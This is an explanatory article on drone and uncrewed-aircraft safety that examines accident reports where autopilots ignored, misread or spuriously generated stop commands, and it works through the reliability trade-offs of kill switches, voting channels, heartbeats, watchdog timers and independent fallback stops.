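Whether a drone responds to a command can also depend on its mode. On 6 May 2021, a pilot was demonstrating a DJI Matrice 300 to the local sheriff's office beside a prison in Young Harris, Georgia. The demonstration ended with the drone hovering above a parked vehicle and the pilot seriously injured. An early news article by Niles, *NTSB Investigating Drone Pilot Injury*, reported that the drone had "ignored a command to land". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, later examined the flight logs. Its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes several restrictions that combined to keep the drone in the air.

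DJI's software prevents flight over prisons and surrounds each prohibited area with a buffer about 20 metres wide. A drone that reaches the edge of this buffer slows down and stops. In one case, a pilot who did not know about the restriction set the drone's home point inside the buffer before takeoff. When he ordered the drone to return about seven minutes into the flight, it stopped at the edge of the buffer, 17 metres from the home point, and hovered about two metres above the ground.

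The buffer stopped the drone from continuing to the home point. The drone could not land where it was because vehicles were underneath, and in return mode the buffer also stopped it from moving to a clearer spot. The pilot tried to move it with the control sticks, but the drone did not respond to them in return mode.

He could have landed the drone by leaving return mode. According to the logs, he left it four times but switched it back on within a few seconds each time, which blocked the sticks again. He then grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull the drone away from the vehicles. The autopilot responded as it would to a gust of wind, increasing thrust to stay in place. He handed the controller to an onlooker and reached for the batteries. A propeller struck his hand several times, damaging tendons and nerves. He held on for several more minutes until the batteries ran out.

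The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's decision to hold the drone in flight, with poor planning and lack of awareness of the airspace as contributing factors. It did not blame the software, which had followed its rules. Still, the pilot had flown for an estimated 1,500 hours, 90 of them on this model, and he did not work out in time which mode was blocking his commands. He said he had never seen a warning about the restricted area, although the logs show that DJI's app displayed one when the drone reached the buffer. He also said the drone had stopped responding before he ordered it to return. The NTSB's report does not explain this earlier problem, so the geofence accounts for the hovering but perhaps not for everything that went wrong.

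### A jet that would not throttle back

In Queensland on 19 June 2020, a pilot never left the wrong mode, whereas the pilot at Young Harris kept returning to it. The ATSB's *Loss of control during taxi, involving RF Designs Mephisto, remotely piloted aircraft* (2022), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, concerns a 35 kg jet that ran ArduPilot and could reach 165 knots. The jet had just landed automatically after a successful test flight, and the pilot wanted to taxi it back to the hangar.

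To take control, the pilot had to turn off automatic mode with a switch on the hand controller. The switch had three positions, two of which meant "on". The pilot moved it one position instead of two, so the aircraft stayed in automatic mode. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward. This was normal practice because the jet engine took six or seven seconds to build enough thrust for taxiing, after which the pilot would pull the throttle back.

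In automatic mode, full throttle could trigger ArduPilot's "abort landing" function, which makes an aircraft climb away from an unsuccessful approach. On this aircraft, the pilot's controller triggered the function when the throttle was above 90% in automatic mode during the landing stage of the mission. The jet met these conditions even though it was already on the ground. The function commanded takeoff thrust and overrode the pilot's attempts to reduce it. As the jet gathered speed near a group of people, the pilot moved the mode switch again, regained control and steered it across the airfield into a fence. The jet suffered minor damage.

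The jet also had a flight termination system that could have cut off its fuel. The pilot could see the danger, but the pilot's controller had no switch for the system. To trigger it, the pilot would have had to radio a colleague at the ground station in the hangar, and there were only seconds to act.

According to the ATSB, the switch, the missing engine cut-off and the pilot's fatigue all contributed. The pilot had been working 12 to 14 hours a day and missed two signs that the automatic mode was still on: the flaps had not retracted, and the switch had clicked only once. The operator had recently changed the switch's middle position from "off" to "on" to make it harder to turn off the automatic mode by accident while the aircraft was far away, but this also made it easier to leave the mode on after landing. The ATSB did not report a software fault, and the log shows that the autopilot behaved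 as programmed.

Afterwards the operator fitted mode switches with only two positions and added a guarded switch that puts the aircraft into manual mode and shuts down the engine. Crews now stop the engine on the runway and push the aircraft back by hand.

Crews of uncrewed boats can also be confused about who is in control. Reuters reported that in June 2025 a US Navy drone boat entered autonomous mode while another boat was towing it, and capsized the towboat. The Wall Street Journal reported that drone boats rejected inputs and idled during a Navy exercise the month before. These press accounts are weaker evidence about causes than an accident report based on logs. People near a boat under tow expect its engine to stay off, so they need a way to keep it off that does not depend on the boat's mode. The idling boats had the opposite problem, because they had stopped but their crews could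 no longer make them do anything else.

### How PX4 can miss a pause

In the cases so far, the autopilot either did not receive an order or had a rule for overriding it. With the PX4 pause flaw, the autopilot accepts the order, but the commander and the navigator do not synchronise the shared variable that holds the vehicle's status.

When the timing goes wrong, the account by Liang and colleagues implies this sequence for the survey drone that is approaching a crane:

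1. The drone is flying a mission, with the next waypoint, beyond the crane, as its target.
2. The operator presses "pause", and the command reaches the drone.
3. The commander records the pause, and the mode changes from mission to hold.
4. The navigator is still working from the old state and keeps the waypoint as the target.
5. The ground station shows "hold", while the position controller steers the drone accurately towards the waypoint.

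Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. If the navigator reads the new status in time, step 4 does not happen and the drone stops. Liang and colleagues do not report how often this fault occurs, so nobody can calculate from their work how many pauses fail on real aircraft. It is one of 29 flaws, out of their 105, that involved modules or stages of a program holding inconsistent information.

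The misleading display delays the operator's response. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second and needs 24 metres to stop should slow down noticeably within a second of the stop command. If it doesn't, and the operator trusts the display for three seconds, the drone travels 36 metres and still needs another 24 metres to stop after a second command that works. An operator who watches the speed instead of the displayed mode could notice the failure after about a second, when the drone has travelled about 12 metres.

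A ground station could make the same comparison automatically and sound an alarm if a multicopter in hold mode is not slowing down. The alarm would also catch other failures with the same symptom, but it would not repair the flaw. To do that, developers would need to make the autopilot change the mode and the target in a single step, or delay reporting "hold" until the navigator has produced the new target.

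Geofences can fail in a similar way. An operator who learns of a new hazard, such as a helicopter landing site, might upload a no-fly zone during a mission. PX4 checks a mission against the geofence before starting it, but Liang and colleagues found that it does not reliably check again when the geofence changes. The drone may therefore fly through the new zone even though PX4 has accepted it. Until developers correct this, an operator would be safer pausing the drone, confirming that it has stopped, and uploading the mission again after uploading the new zone.

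### When the action does not stop the drone

An autopilot can carry out a command correctly and still put the drone in danger. Liang and colleagues describe an operator who moves the home position during a flight to a point inside a no-fly zone. PX4 does not consistently check the new position against the zones, so the mistake can go unnoticed until the operator orders a return, perhaps much later, and the drone flies into the zone.

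Two correct responses can also undo each other. When a drone enters a no-fly zone, PX4 tries to move it back out. In a narrow corridor between two such zones, a gust or the drone's own momentum may push it into the zone ahead. PX4 then backs it out and into the zone behind, which triggers a move forward again. Liang and colleagues found that a drone could remain trapped in this way until the operator took over. A test with only one zone would not reveal the problem.

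Cutting the power also has limits, because it ends the flight without controlling where the aircraft comes down. Had the Airspeeder's kill switch worked, the aircraft would still have moved forward as it fell, and the pilot had been flying it at up to 25 metres per second, above the limit of 11. A crew therefore has to decide before takeoff how fast and how close to people the aircraft can fly.

An investigator therefore needs records of the drone's movements and the messages that passed between its parts. It helps to put the ground station and drone logs on one timeline, correcting for any difference between their clocks, and then work through the steps in order.

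| Step | What the crew sees | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | No response, or nobody nearby has a control for the order they need | Saved commands from the ground station, radio calls, the layout of the controller | Give the person watching the drone a direct stop control, and record its use |
| Received | The drone keeps its last command or starts its lost-link response | Acknowledgements, signal strength at both ends, the state of antennas and wiring | Use a two-way link with an alarm, and test the range of every link with the equipment installed |
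| Accepted | The sticks, the disarm switch or the return button have no effect | Refusal messages, the mode, switch positions, the exact parameters of the command | Make the mode obvious, practise leaving it, and test emergency orders on a simulated drone in flight |
| Acted on | The display shows the new mode, but the drone does not slow down | The times at which the mode, the target and the measured speed changed | Change the mode and the target together, and sound an alarm if the drone keeps moving |
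| Stopped the drone | The drone responds but ends up in a dangerous place or cannot finish | The home position, geofences, obstacles, speed and height | Check the destination again whenever home or a geofence changes, and limit speed near people |

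## Shutdowns that nobody ordered

A mechanism for stopping a drone's motors can activate when nobody has ordered it, so a kill switch, disarm command or automatic parachute also adds a new way to crash. Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants have the same problem. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restoration among the effects of unwanted activation. A drone's crew has far less time to respond, since a multicopter that loses power at 60 metres hits the ground in about three and a half seconds. In each of the following cases, motors or engines stopped in flight without an order from the crew.

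### A landing registered at 66 metres

Many drones stop their motors automatically after landing, so their software has to detect when they are on the ground. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon. One MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its landing pad, cut power to its propellers while still 66 metres up and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 56 metres.

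Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, based on NTSB documents. The drones used lidar, which estimates height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground. According to the documents, a software update had made the lidar sensors more prone to error in rain, and faulty readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers.

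The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in at touchdown. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. At 66 metres nothing would have pressed either switch, so a false lidar reading would not have been enough to confirm a landing. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one source suggested that the reason was a change in how Amazon delivers packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' backyards, but the MK30 drops packages from about four metres.

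Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and regulators had reviewed and validated the design. She also said the company now uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but declined to describe how this works.

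The role of rain is disputed. Bloomberg described a light rain that morning, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. In its probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB blamed an improper altitude indication "from a recent software update" and mentioned neither rain nor lidar. What set off the false reading is less certain. Amazon separately found that dust at its Arizona site could interfere with the drones' altitude readings, and it stopped commercial flights from January to April 2025 to deal with this.

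### Commands from the wrong source

A false command can have the same effect as a false sensor reading. On 25 March 2025, a 39 kg Phoenix Wings Orca, which takes off vertically and then flies on wings, was returning from a farm to a field beside Coventry Hospital. According to the AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), one pilot was controlling it from a ground station some miles away, while a safety pilot stood at the landing site with a hand controller that could also disarm the aircraft. The hand controller had a short range and lost contact with the Orca each time the aircraft flew to the farm.

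About 1.3 km from the hospital, the Orca came back into range. The switch on the safety pilot's controller was at "disarm", and the aircraft cut power to its motors almost immediately. It held its height for a moment, then stalled and fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre. It injured nobody.

Phoenix Wings had foreseen this situation and intended the software to ignore a controller that was already at "disarm" when contact resumed. The software was supposed to respond only after someone moved the switch to "arm" and back again. In November 2024, the company released an update with a filter that delayed the controller's signal by 200 milliseconds to remove brief glitches. The filter stopped this protection from working, and the company had not tested the update against this scenario.

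The AAIB blamed the combination of the software bug and the position of the switch. The two pilots were supposed to agree their settings by radio, but their checklist did not require one to read out a setting and the other to confirm it. According to the manufacturer, no other operator of the Orca used a safety pilot. The second controller was there for safety, but it also let a forgotten switch act directly on the motors.

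The Orca also had a parachute, which should have opened automatically once the aircraft was falling faster than about 10 metres per second. The aircraft reached about 15, but the parachute stayed shut because the disarm command that cut the power had also disabled the parachute. The manual mentioned this, but the operator had not realised it. Even a working parachute might not have slowed the aircraft fully, because the manufacturer's minimum height for using it was 60 metres and the Orca would already have been falling.

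Phoenix Wings corrected the software and considered preventing anyone from disarming the Orca in flight. The operator added a check that the two controllers match.

Electrical noise can produce a shutdown command even when every switch is in the right position. On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5, a fixed-wing drone weighing up to 180 kg, was circling near Lydd Airport in Kent when both its engines stopped. A pilot waiting beside the runway to take over for the landing noticed that he could no longer hear them, and he glided the aircraft down undamaged. The AR5 has no onboard starter, so nobody could have restarted the engines in the air. The crew in the ground station reported no alarm and learned of the failure only when the aircraft left its expected track.

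The AAIB's *G-TEKV* (2021) traces the probable cause of the shutdown to the radio link from the runway pilot's controller. The link sent the autopilot an ignition value between 0 and 2,047 fifty times a second. Any value above a set threshold meant "off", and one such value was enough to stop both engines. Computers store numbers as bits, which are ones and zeros, and changing either of two bits in the normal "on" value would push it over the threshold.

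The incident probably began in the electrical hardware, when interference from the aircraft's own power unit corrupted the data. The same error on a rudder channel would have had almost no effect, because a correct value would have arrived 0.02 seconds later, before the rudder could move noticeably. An engine without a starter cannot restart when the correct value arrives, so the rule in the software turned a momentary error into a permanent loss of power.

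Tekever had seen this before, in June 2020, when both engines of another AR5 stopped during a ground test in Portugal. The company modified the circuit that combined the signals from the aircraft's two receivers, and afterwards it could not reproduce the shutdown, although it still detected noise in tests. It also prepared a software change that required ten consecutive "off" values, but judged it "not a critical update" and installed it only on new aircraft and those returning to the factory, so the aircraft at Lydd did not have it. Tekever has since installed the change on the whole fleet, bypassed the circuit and disabled the "off" command when the aircraft is more than 500 metres from the runway pilot.

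Ten values at 50 per second take 0.2 seconds, the same as the delay in the Orca's filter. An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second travels five metres in that time, so the delay does little harm when someone does need to stop the engines. The delay protects against a brief error but would not have helped with the Orca's switch, which sent "disarm" continuously.

### A termination command meant for another flight

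On 29 March 1999, the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a $45 million reconnaissance drone with a 35-metre wingspan, after it received a genuine termination command that was not intended for it. The drone was flying at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California when it picked up the signal from more than 250 km away. Flight International reports that a termination transmitter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was being tested for Global Hawk flights the following month. Thompson writes in Time that the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral dive. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that it crashed inside a restricted area and injured nobody.

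Norris, also in Flight International, gives the manufacturer's account. The termination system monitored three radio tones. Losing the first tone made the aircraft return to base, the second armed the termination system, and the third kept the armed system from firing. The aircraft happened to bank as the Nellis signal arrived, and the turn briefly cut off the third tone.

AP (1999) gives a different explanation from the Air Force's accident board. It reports that the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from its home base, Edwards, and began receiving the next strongest one. But according to Flight International, no termination transmitter was operating at Edwards during the flight. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless AP meant some other signal from Edwards. The accounts agree that the receiver could not distinguish a command for this aircraft from a test meant for another.

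Planners coordinated frequencies only within each range area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas. This may have worked for low-flying aircraft, because hills and the curve of the Earth would have blocked signals from distant transmitters. But at 41,000 feet the radio horizon is about 460 km away, so Nellis was well within line of sight. The published findings concern the radio signal and its management, and include no fault in the flight software.

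The drone could not check whether the termination command was addressed to it. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists the crash as one reason why the Air Force and NASA developed encrypted termination commands, along with the accidental termination of a target missile in November 2001. The new system sends digital messages with error correction, and its ground equipment can address a particular vehicle. It first flew with production equipment in July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash.

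### When a drone really is in trouble

A termination system can also respond to a real problem more drastically than the problem requires. On 9 May 2019, a Matternet M2, a four-propeller delivery drone, was flying back to Zurich's University Hospital after delivering blood samples. About a minute after takeoff, it began to vibrate and then pitch violently. Its termination system stopped all four motors about 100 metres above the ground and ejected a parachute. A sharp edge on the drone cut the parachute's line, and the aircraft fell into a wood about 50 metres from a group of young children. Nobody was injured.

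*Final Report No. 2390*, by Switzerland's transport accident investigators (STSB), explains what triggered the termination system. The drone had three units for measuring motion, but its software, based on a 2017 version of ArduPilot, could run only two calculations of the drone's movement in parallel. Matternet had configured it to use the first and third units. When their data diverged, the software could detect the disagreement but had no third calculation to show which was wrong. The second unit still gave readings similar to the first, but the software was not using it. Matternet had set the termination system to trigger directly when the disagreement passed a limit, and the motors stopped 22 seconds after the readings diverged.

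The STSB attributed the shutdown to vibrations of unknown origin and the software's lack of resilience. It thought a bird strike or an already damaged propeller had most likely caused the vibrations, and that the third unit was probably working. All three units recorded strong vibrations, so a third calculation might not have saved the drone. The investigators claimed only that newer software could have isolated the diverging signal and given the flight director, who was supervising remotely, more time to end the flight in a controlled way.

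An earlier accident, in January 2019, is a clearer example of an unnecessary termination. An almost identical drone lost its satellite positioning and immediately fired its termination system. STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023) points out that the drone was still stable, so a landing under power would not have been fundamentally impossible. The STSB asked the Swiss aviation regulator to ensure that the manufacturer made the drone try to end the flight in a controlled way before releasing the parachute. The regulator agreed in principle but replied that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was responsible for drone designs and that existing risk assessments covered the point. It considered the recommendation implemented.

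Trying a milder response first makes sense even when the parachute works. The STSB calculated that an empty M2 under its parachute would hit the ground with about 118 joules of energy, well above the 80 joules that many authorities treat as the threshold for fatal injury.

### One signal with authority over the motors

In most of these cases, the software stopped the motors on a single signal without comparing it with other evidence, though such evidence was often available. A drone that was 66 metres up cannot be on the ground a second later. Crews rarely want to disarm an aircraft in fast forward flight, so the Orca's speed alone was a reason to question the command. The AR5 had received a normal "on" value a fiftieth of a second before the false "off". The Global Hawk, however, had nothing on board to compare with the signal, because the tones did not identify the aircraft they were for.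 The M2 fits the pattern less well, since it really was flying badly, but its software also cut the power without checking the one sensor that could have resolved the disagreement.

Engineers call such a comparison a plausibility check. A check that blocks false commands can also block genuine ones. PX4 blocks disarming in most flight modes, which would have saved the Orca but can leave a crew unable to stop a drone that is heading towards people.

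Designers face a similar choice when they decide what a single device should do if it fails. If the Airspeeder's kill switch had cut the power whenever its own battery died, a dead battery could have brought down a working aircraft. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes this side effect of fail-safe design and recommends calculating how often unwanted activations will occur.

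### Counting both errors

Letting several channels vote can reduce both errors. A channel is a complete path that can call for a stop, with its own sensor or receiver. Suppose that each channel fails to act on 1% of the occasions when it is needed (p = 0.01) and acts wrongly on 0.1% of flights (q = 0.001). Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

If either of two channels can stop the drone, a needed stop fails only when both channels fail, which has probability p × p, or 0.0001. But a false alarm in either channel will also stop the drone, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − q)², or about 0.002.

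If both channels must agree before the drone shuts down, a single dead channel blocks the stop. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)², or about 0.02. An unwanted shutdown requires two wrong signals, which has a probability of q × q, or 0.000001.

If two of three channels must agree, the stop fails when at least two have failed. There are three pairs, so the probability is roughly 3p², or 0.0003. The exact formula subtracts 2p³, because adding up the pairs triple-counts the case in which all three channels fail. By the same reasoning, the probability of an unwanted shutdown is about 3q², or 0.000003.

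The two probabilities are not directly comparable, because a channel can act wrongly on any flight but can fail to act only when the drone needs to be stopped. The last two columns below assume that the drone needs to be stopped on one flight in 1,000. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Channels needed to stop the drone | Fails when needed | Acts wrongly, per flight | Missed stops per million flights | Unwanted shutdowns per million flights |
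|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 20 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.3 | 3 |

Because real emergencies are rare, even a fairly reliable stopping device may mostly shut down healthy aircraft. A million flights would include about 1,000 genuine emergencies, and a device with one channel would cause about 1,000 unwanted shutdowns. Adding a second channel that can act alone almost eliminates missed stops, but it doubles the number of healthy drones that fall.

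Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, count how many dead channels an arrangement can tolerate and still act. Either-of-two and two-of-three can each tolerate one, while both-of-two can tolerate none. For false shutdown signals, both-of-two and two-of-three can each tolerate one, while either-of-two can tolerate none. An arrangement therefore needs at least three channels to tolerate one faulty channel of either kind.

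These figures also depend on how long a wrong signal lasts. Brief glitches in two channels would have to coincide to cause an unwanted shutdown, so one is less likely than the table indicates. A channel stuck at "stop" is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed for many flights while the others outvote it. Where two channels must both agree to stop the drone, the other channel can then stop it alone. The autopilot should therefore warn the crew whenever one channel disagrees with the rest, and the crew should not take off again until they know why.

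### What shared causes do to the figures

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. The MK30 crashes are a reason not to assume that they do. Two aircraft with separate sensors made the same error within four minutes of each other after the same update. If each had carried a second lidar running the same software, both lidars might well have wrongly indicated that the drone had landed.

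Suppose one in ten of a channel's wrong signals comes from a cause that affects every channel at once. The probability of an unwanted shutdown from that cause alone is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001 per flight. This is 100 times the figure for two independent channels that must agree, and more than 30 times the figure for two of three. Adding more channels of the same kind would not reduce this probability. If one in ten failures to act were also shared, the chance that an either-of-two arrangement misses a needed stop would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.001. The one-in-ten figure is only an example, but *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives such proportions from operating experience in the petroleum industry.

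Channels that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail from the same cause. A squat switch responds to contact with the ground and does not depend on reflected laser light. But the same mud could jam two squat switches on one drone, so they are not fully independent.

### Choosing an arrangement

Over empty ground, an unwanted shutdown usually destroys only the aircraft, while a missed stop may let it fly on to somewhere with people. This favours letting either channel act, but how strongly depends on how often the drone needs stopping. With the figures in the table, either-of-two results in about 20 fewer missed stops per million flights than both-of-two, but about 2,000 more unwanted shutdowns. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed stop does at least 100 times as much harm as an unwanted shutdown. This break-even ratio is q/(dp), where d is the proportion of flights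 on which the drone needs stopping. For an untried prototype that needs stopping on one flight in 20, the ratio drops to two, so either-of-two is a sensible choice for early tests over a cleared range.

Cutting a drone's power over a crowd can kill people, so a single false signal should not be enough to do it. Requiring two channels to agree prevents most false alarms, but then one genuine stop in 50 fails, and the drone may fly into the crowd. Requiring any two of three channels to agree is better if the aircraft can carry the extra equipment. With only two channels, designers can let either one order the drone to move away and land, but require both to agree before the power is cut. This works only while the drone can still fly under control.

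Putting a crew on a rocket changes who its termination system can endanger, even if the system stays the same. NASA (2023) warns that commercial termination systems for uncrewed rockets protect the public and ground crews but lack the safeguards against accidental firing that a crewed rocket needs. Its checklist for crewed rockets includes arming the system only when firing is imminent and designing it so that two faults together cannot set it off. Late arming would also help a drone, because a shutdown channel can cause an unwanted shutdown only while it has authority over the motors.

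A crowded radio band can make both false and missed shutdowns more likely, because interference may corrupt a signal into a false command or block a real one. If interference blocked each of two radio channels one time in ten, independently, a drone that stopped only when both received the command would miss 19% of needed stops. A drone that stopped when either received it would miss only 1%, but it would accept a false command from either radio. Designers can avoid much of this trade-off by giving each command an address and a code, so that the receiver rejects noise and other people's transmissions. False commands then become rare enough to let either radio stop the drone alone, preferably on separate bands so that one source of interference is less likely to block both. Neither measure helps if interference blocks both bands, so at least one channel should be able to stop the drone without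 a radio signal.

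## Designing a stop that does not depend on the main software

A stop triggered on board needs no radio link, but if it runs inside the autopilot, the fault that makes it necessary may also disable it. To prevent this, a designer has to choose a fallback, decide what triggers it and keep the stop separate from the autopilot. The flight area also needs enough empty ground around it for the stop to take effect before the drone reaches anyone.

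### Matching the fallback to what still works

A fallback is what the drone does when it cannot safely continue its task, and it should not depend on the part that has failed. To check this, a designer can assume that each part in turn has failed and write down the mildest action still possible. For instance, a drone that has lost its radio link can still fly home, but if the autopilot stops running, only equipment outside it can act, such as a parachute with its own trigger.

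It makes sense to design the stop around the most common failures first. *A perspective on the Alauda drone crash at Goodwood Festival of Speed* (Williams, 2021) cites the AAIB's figure that a quarter of drone operators in Britain have lost a drone. Battery loss, poor signal or a technology failure caused more than half of those losses.

The drone also needs somewhere to land. Mejias and Roberts point out that the nearest site is not always the safest, and that the aircraft may have a fault or face difficult weather on the way. If a drone cannot recognise people and vehicles below it, its crew has to choose landing sites before takeoff.

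The designer must also find out how long the drone can keep up each fallback action. Some aircraft can hover for only a few minutes, so hovering can be a riskier fallback than it looks.

### A lost-link response that lasted one second

On 24 October 2016, an operator was demonstrating a Lockheed Martin Stalker XE at Mount Disappointment in Victoria, Australia. The drone had wings and an ordinary propeller, plus four lifting motors for vertical takeoff and landing. The operator had loaded the latest autopilot software the day before. The ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017) gives this sequence:

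1. The drone climbed to about 300 feet but did not change to forward flight. It had risen above the ground antenna, which transmitted very little straight upwards, and the link dropped about 80 seconds after launch.
2. Two seconds later, the lost-link response told the drone to keep its altitude, fly to the launch point, descend and land.
3. One second after that, a coding error made the software issue another command. The drone stayed in a hover, and nothing the operator sent could change that.
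4. After about five minutes, the operator selected "abort", which should have made the drone land at the launch point, and then noticed that the link was down. Pointing the antenna at the drone did not help, but switching on a second radio restored the link.
5. The operator had expected the ground station to keep sending "abort" until the drone acknowledged it. It did not, and the operator could not select the command again.
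6. Eleven minutes after launch, heat from the high current unsoldered a main power cable. The motors stopped and the drone fell to the ground, injuring nobody.

The investigators traced the long hover to the coding error, which the manufacturer's tests had not detected. The hardware that finally broke was the wiring, which Lockheed Martin had designed to supply vertical climb power for two minutes and had tested for three.

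The original fallback, landing, was a good choice. It did not need the radio link, and at an assumed descent rate of 2 metres per second, the drone would have been on the ground a little over two minutes after launch. But the fallback and the error that cancelled it were in the same software, so the drone had no second way to end the hover.

A separate timer that measured only how long the lifting motors had been running could have provided an independent stop. At the same descent rate, a landing from 300 feet takes about 46 seconds, so the timer would have had to order the landing by about two and a quarter minutes to finish within the three-minute test. It would also have needed authority to override the autopilot's hover command, or the faulty command would have blocked the timer's order too.

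The ground station also needed changing. An operator should be able to send a stop command as often as necessary, and the display should show whether the drone has acknowledged it.

### What should happen when a signal disappears

One kind of stop acts only when it receives a command, so it needs power and a working signal at that moment. If its battery dies or its antenna breaks, the stop will not work, and the crew may not find out until they need it. The Airspeeder's kill switch worked this way.

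Another kind of stop activates when it loses its own power or no longer receives a heartbeat, a short message that the ground station or the autopilot sends at regular intervals. Most breakages therefore stop the drone, whether or not it needs to stop.

Like the AAIB, Williams, a consultant on interference between electronic devices, would have preferred this second arrangement for the Airspeeder.

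If a stop waits for an order, radio interference can block that order and leave the drone in flight, whereas if the stop depends on heartbeats, the same interference brings down a healthy drone. At Goodwood, the pilot's transmitter used a frequency just above a band in which mobile phones transmit. Williams estimates that a phone in the viewing area would have needed little more than the transmitter's 10 milliwatts to degrade the signal, and the standard allows phones up to 2 watts. A radio check on an empty airfield, before the audience arrives with its phones, could easily miss this problem.

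If the stop is triggered by a radioed command, repeating the command makes it more likely to arrive. If each transmission has an even chance of getting through, ten independent transmissions would all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts.

If the stop uses heartbeats, its designer has to decide how many missed in a row should trigger it. Suppose a ground station sends ten heartbeats a second and one in ten is lost at random. A stop that acts after five missed in a row, or half a second, would needlessly end about one in ten 20-minute flights. Waiting for ten, or one second, reduces this to about one flight in a million, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres before the stop begins. Real interference often comes in bursts, and a two-second burst would trigger the stop at either setting.

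The response can also depend on which signal is lost. Radio contact often fails while the drone itself is working properly, so losing a radio heartbeat should trigger a mild response, such as holding position and then returning. If the Orca's motors had stopped whenever its hand controller lost contact, it would have crashed on every trip to the farm. The autopilot can also send a heartbeat to a separate stop device along a short wire, which is much less exposed to interference. If that heartbeat is lost, the autopilot has probably stopped working, and a parachute may be the best remaining choice.

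Some systems combine the two designs. According to its manufacturer, the Global Hawk's termination system needed one tone to arm it and then fired when another tone stopped. Stopping the engine when the signal is lost is safer for an uncrewed boat than for an aircraft, because the boat stays afloat. However, its operators may be left with a boat they cannot move, like the ones that idled during the US Navy's exercise.

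### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that counts down independently of the program it monitors. The program must reset the counter before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the processor or triggers a separate stop.

How well a watchdog protects the drone depends on which part of the program resets its counter. If a small routine does so on a fixed schedule, it may keep running after the position controller has frozen, and the watchdog will never act. It is better to have every essential task set a marker when it finishes. The program then resets the counter only if all the markers are set, and clears them for the next round. Some watchdogs also act if a reset comes too early, which can reveal a program stuck in a short loop.

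Restarting the processor in flight takes time, and a multicopter without thrust falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second and nearly 20 metres in two seconds. It may also tumble. A restart may therefore be enough for a fixed-wing drone that can glide, but a multicopter at low height needs a second controller that is already running.

A watchdog would not have helped the Stalker. The drone's software was still running and producing commands, so it could have kept resetting the counter throughout the 11 minutes.

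### What independence is worth

Suppose a drone goes out of control once in every 1,000 flying hours, and its separate stop fails once in every 100 times it is used. If the two failures are independent, the drone goes out of control and cannot be stopped 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times per flying hour, or once in every 100,000 hours.

If one in ten losses of control has a cause that also disables the stop, these cases alone occur 0.0001 times per hour. The stop still fails once in 100 times in the remaining cases, which adds 0.0009 × 0.01, or 0.000009. The total is about 0.00011 per hour, or roughly once in 9,000 hours, which is 11 times as often as before.

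In general, the drone goes out of control without a working stop at a rate of λ[β + (1 − β)p]. Here λ is the rate at which the drone goes out of control, β is the proportion of those events that also disable the stop, and p is the chance that the stop fails in the others. With the figures above, making the stop ten times more reliable would reduce the combined rate only from 0.000109 to 0.000101 per hour. Reducing the shared causes from 10% to 1% would reduce it to about 0.00002 per hour. Once β is larger than p, a designer gains more by removing shared causes than by improving the stop.

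The designer can look for these causes by listing everything that the autopilot and the stop have in common.

| What they share | How one fault can defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A freeze halts the autopilot and the stop together | Run the stop on its own small processor |
| Power | A flat battery or loose connector shuts down both | Give the stop its own battery and show the crew its charge |
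| Radio | Interference or a broken antenna blocks both links | Use different bands and antennas, and include a trigger that needs no radio |
| Sensors | A wrong reading misleads both | Give the stop a sensor that works on a different principle |
| Code | Both programs contain the same mistake | Write a short separate program and check its specification separately |

The parts may also share a location, as the Airspeeder's two radio systems did in their single box.

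Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification. They ran a million tests and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. A second full autopilot written by another team may therefore fail in the same situations as the first. A stop program that performs a much simpler task gives programmers fewer chances to repeat the autopilot's mistakes, and people can check all of it.

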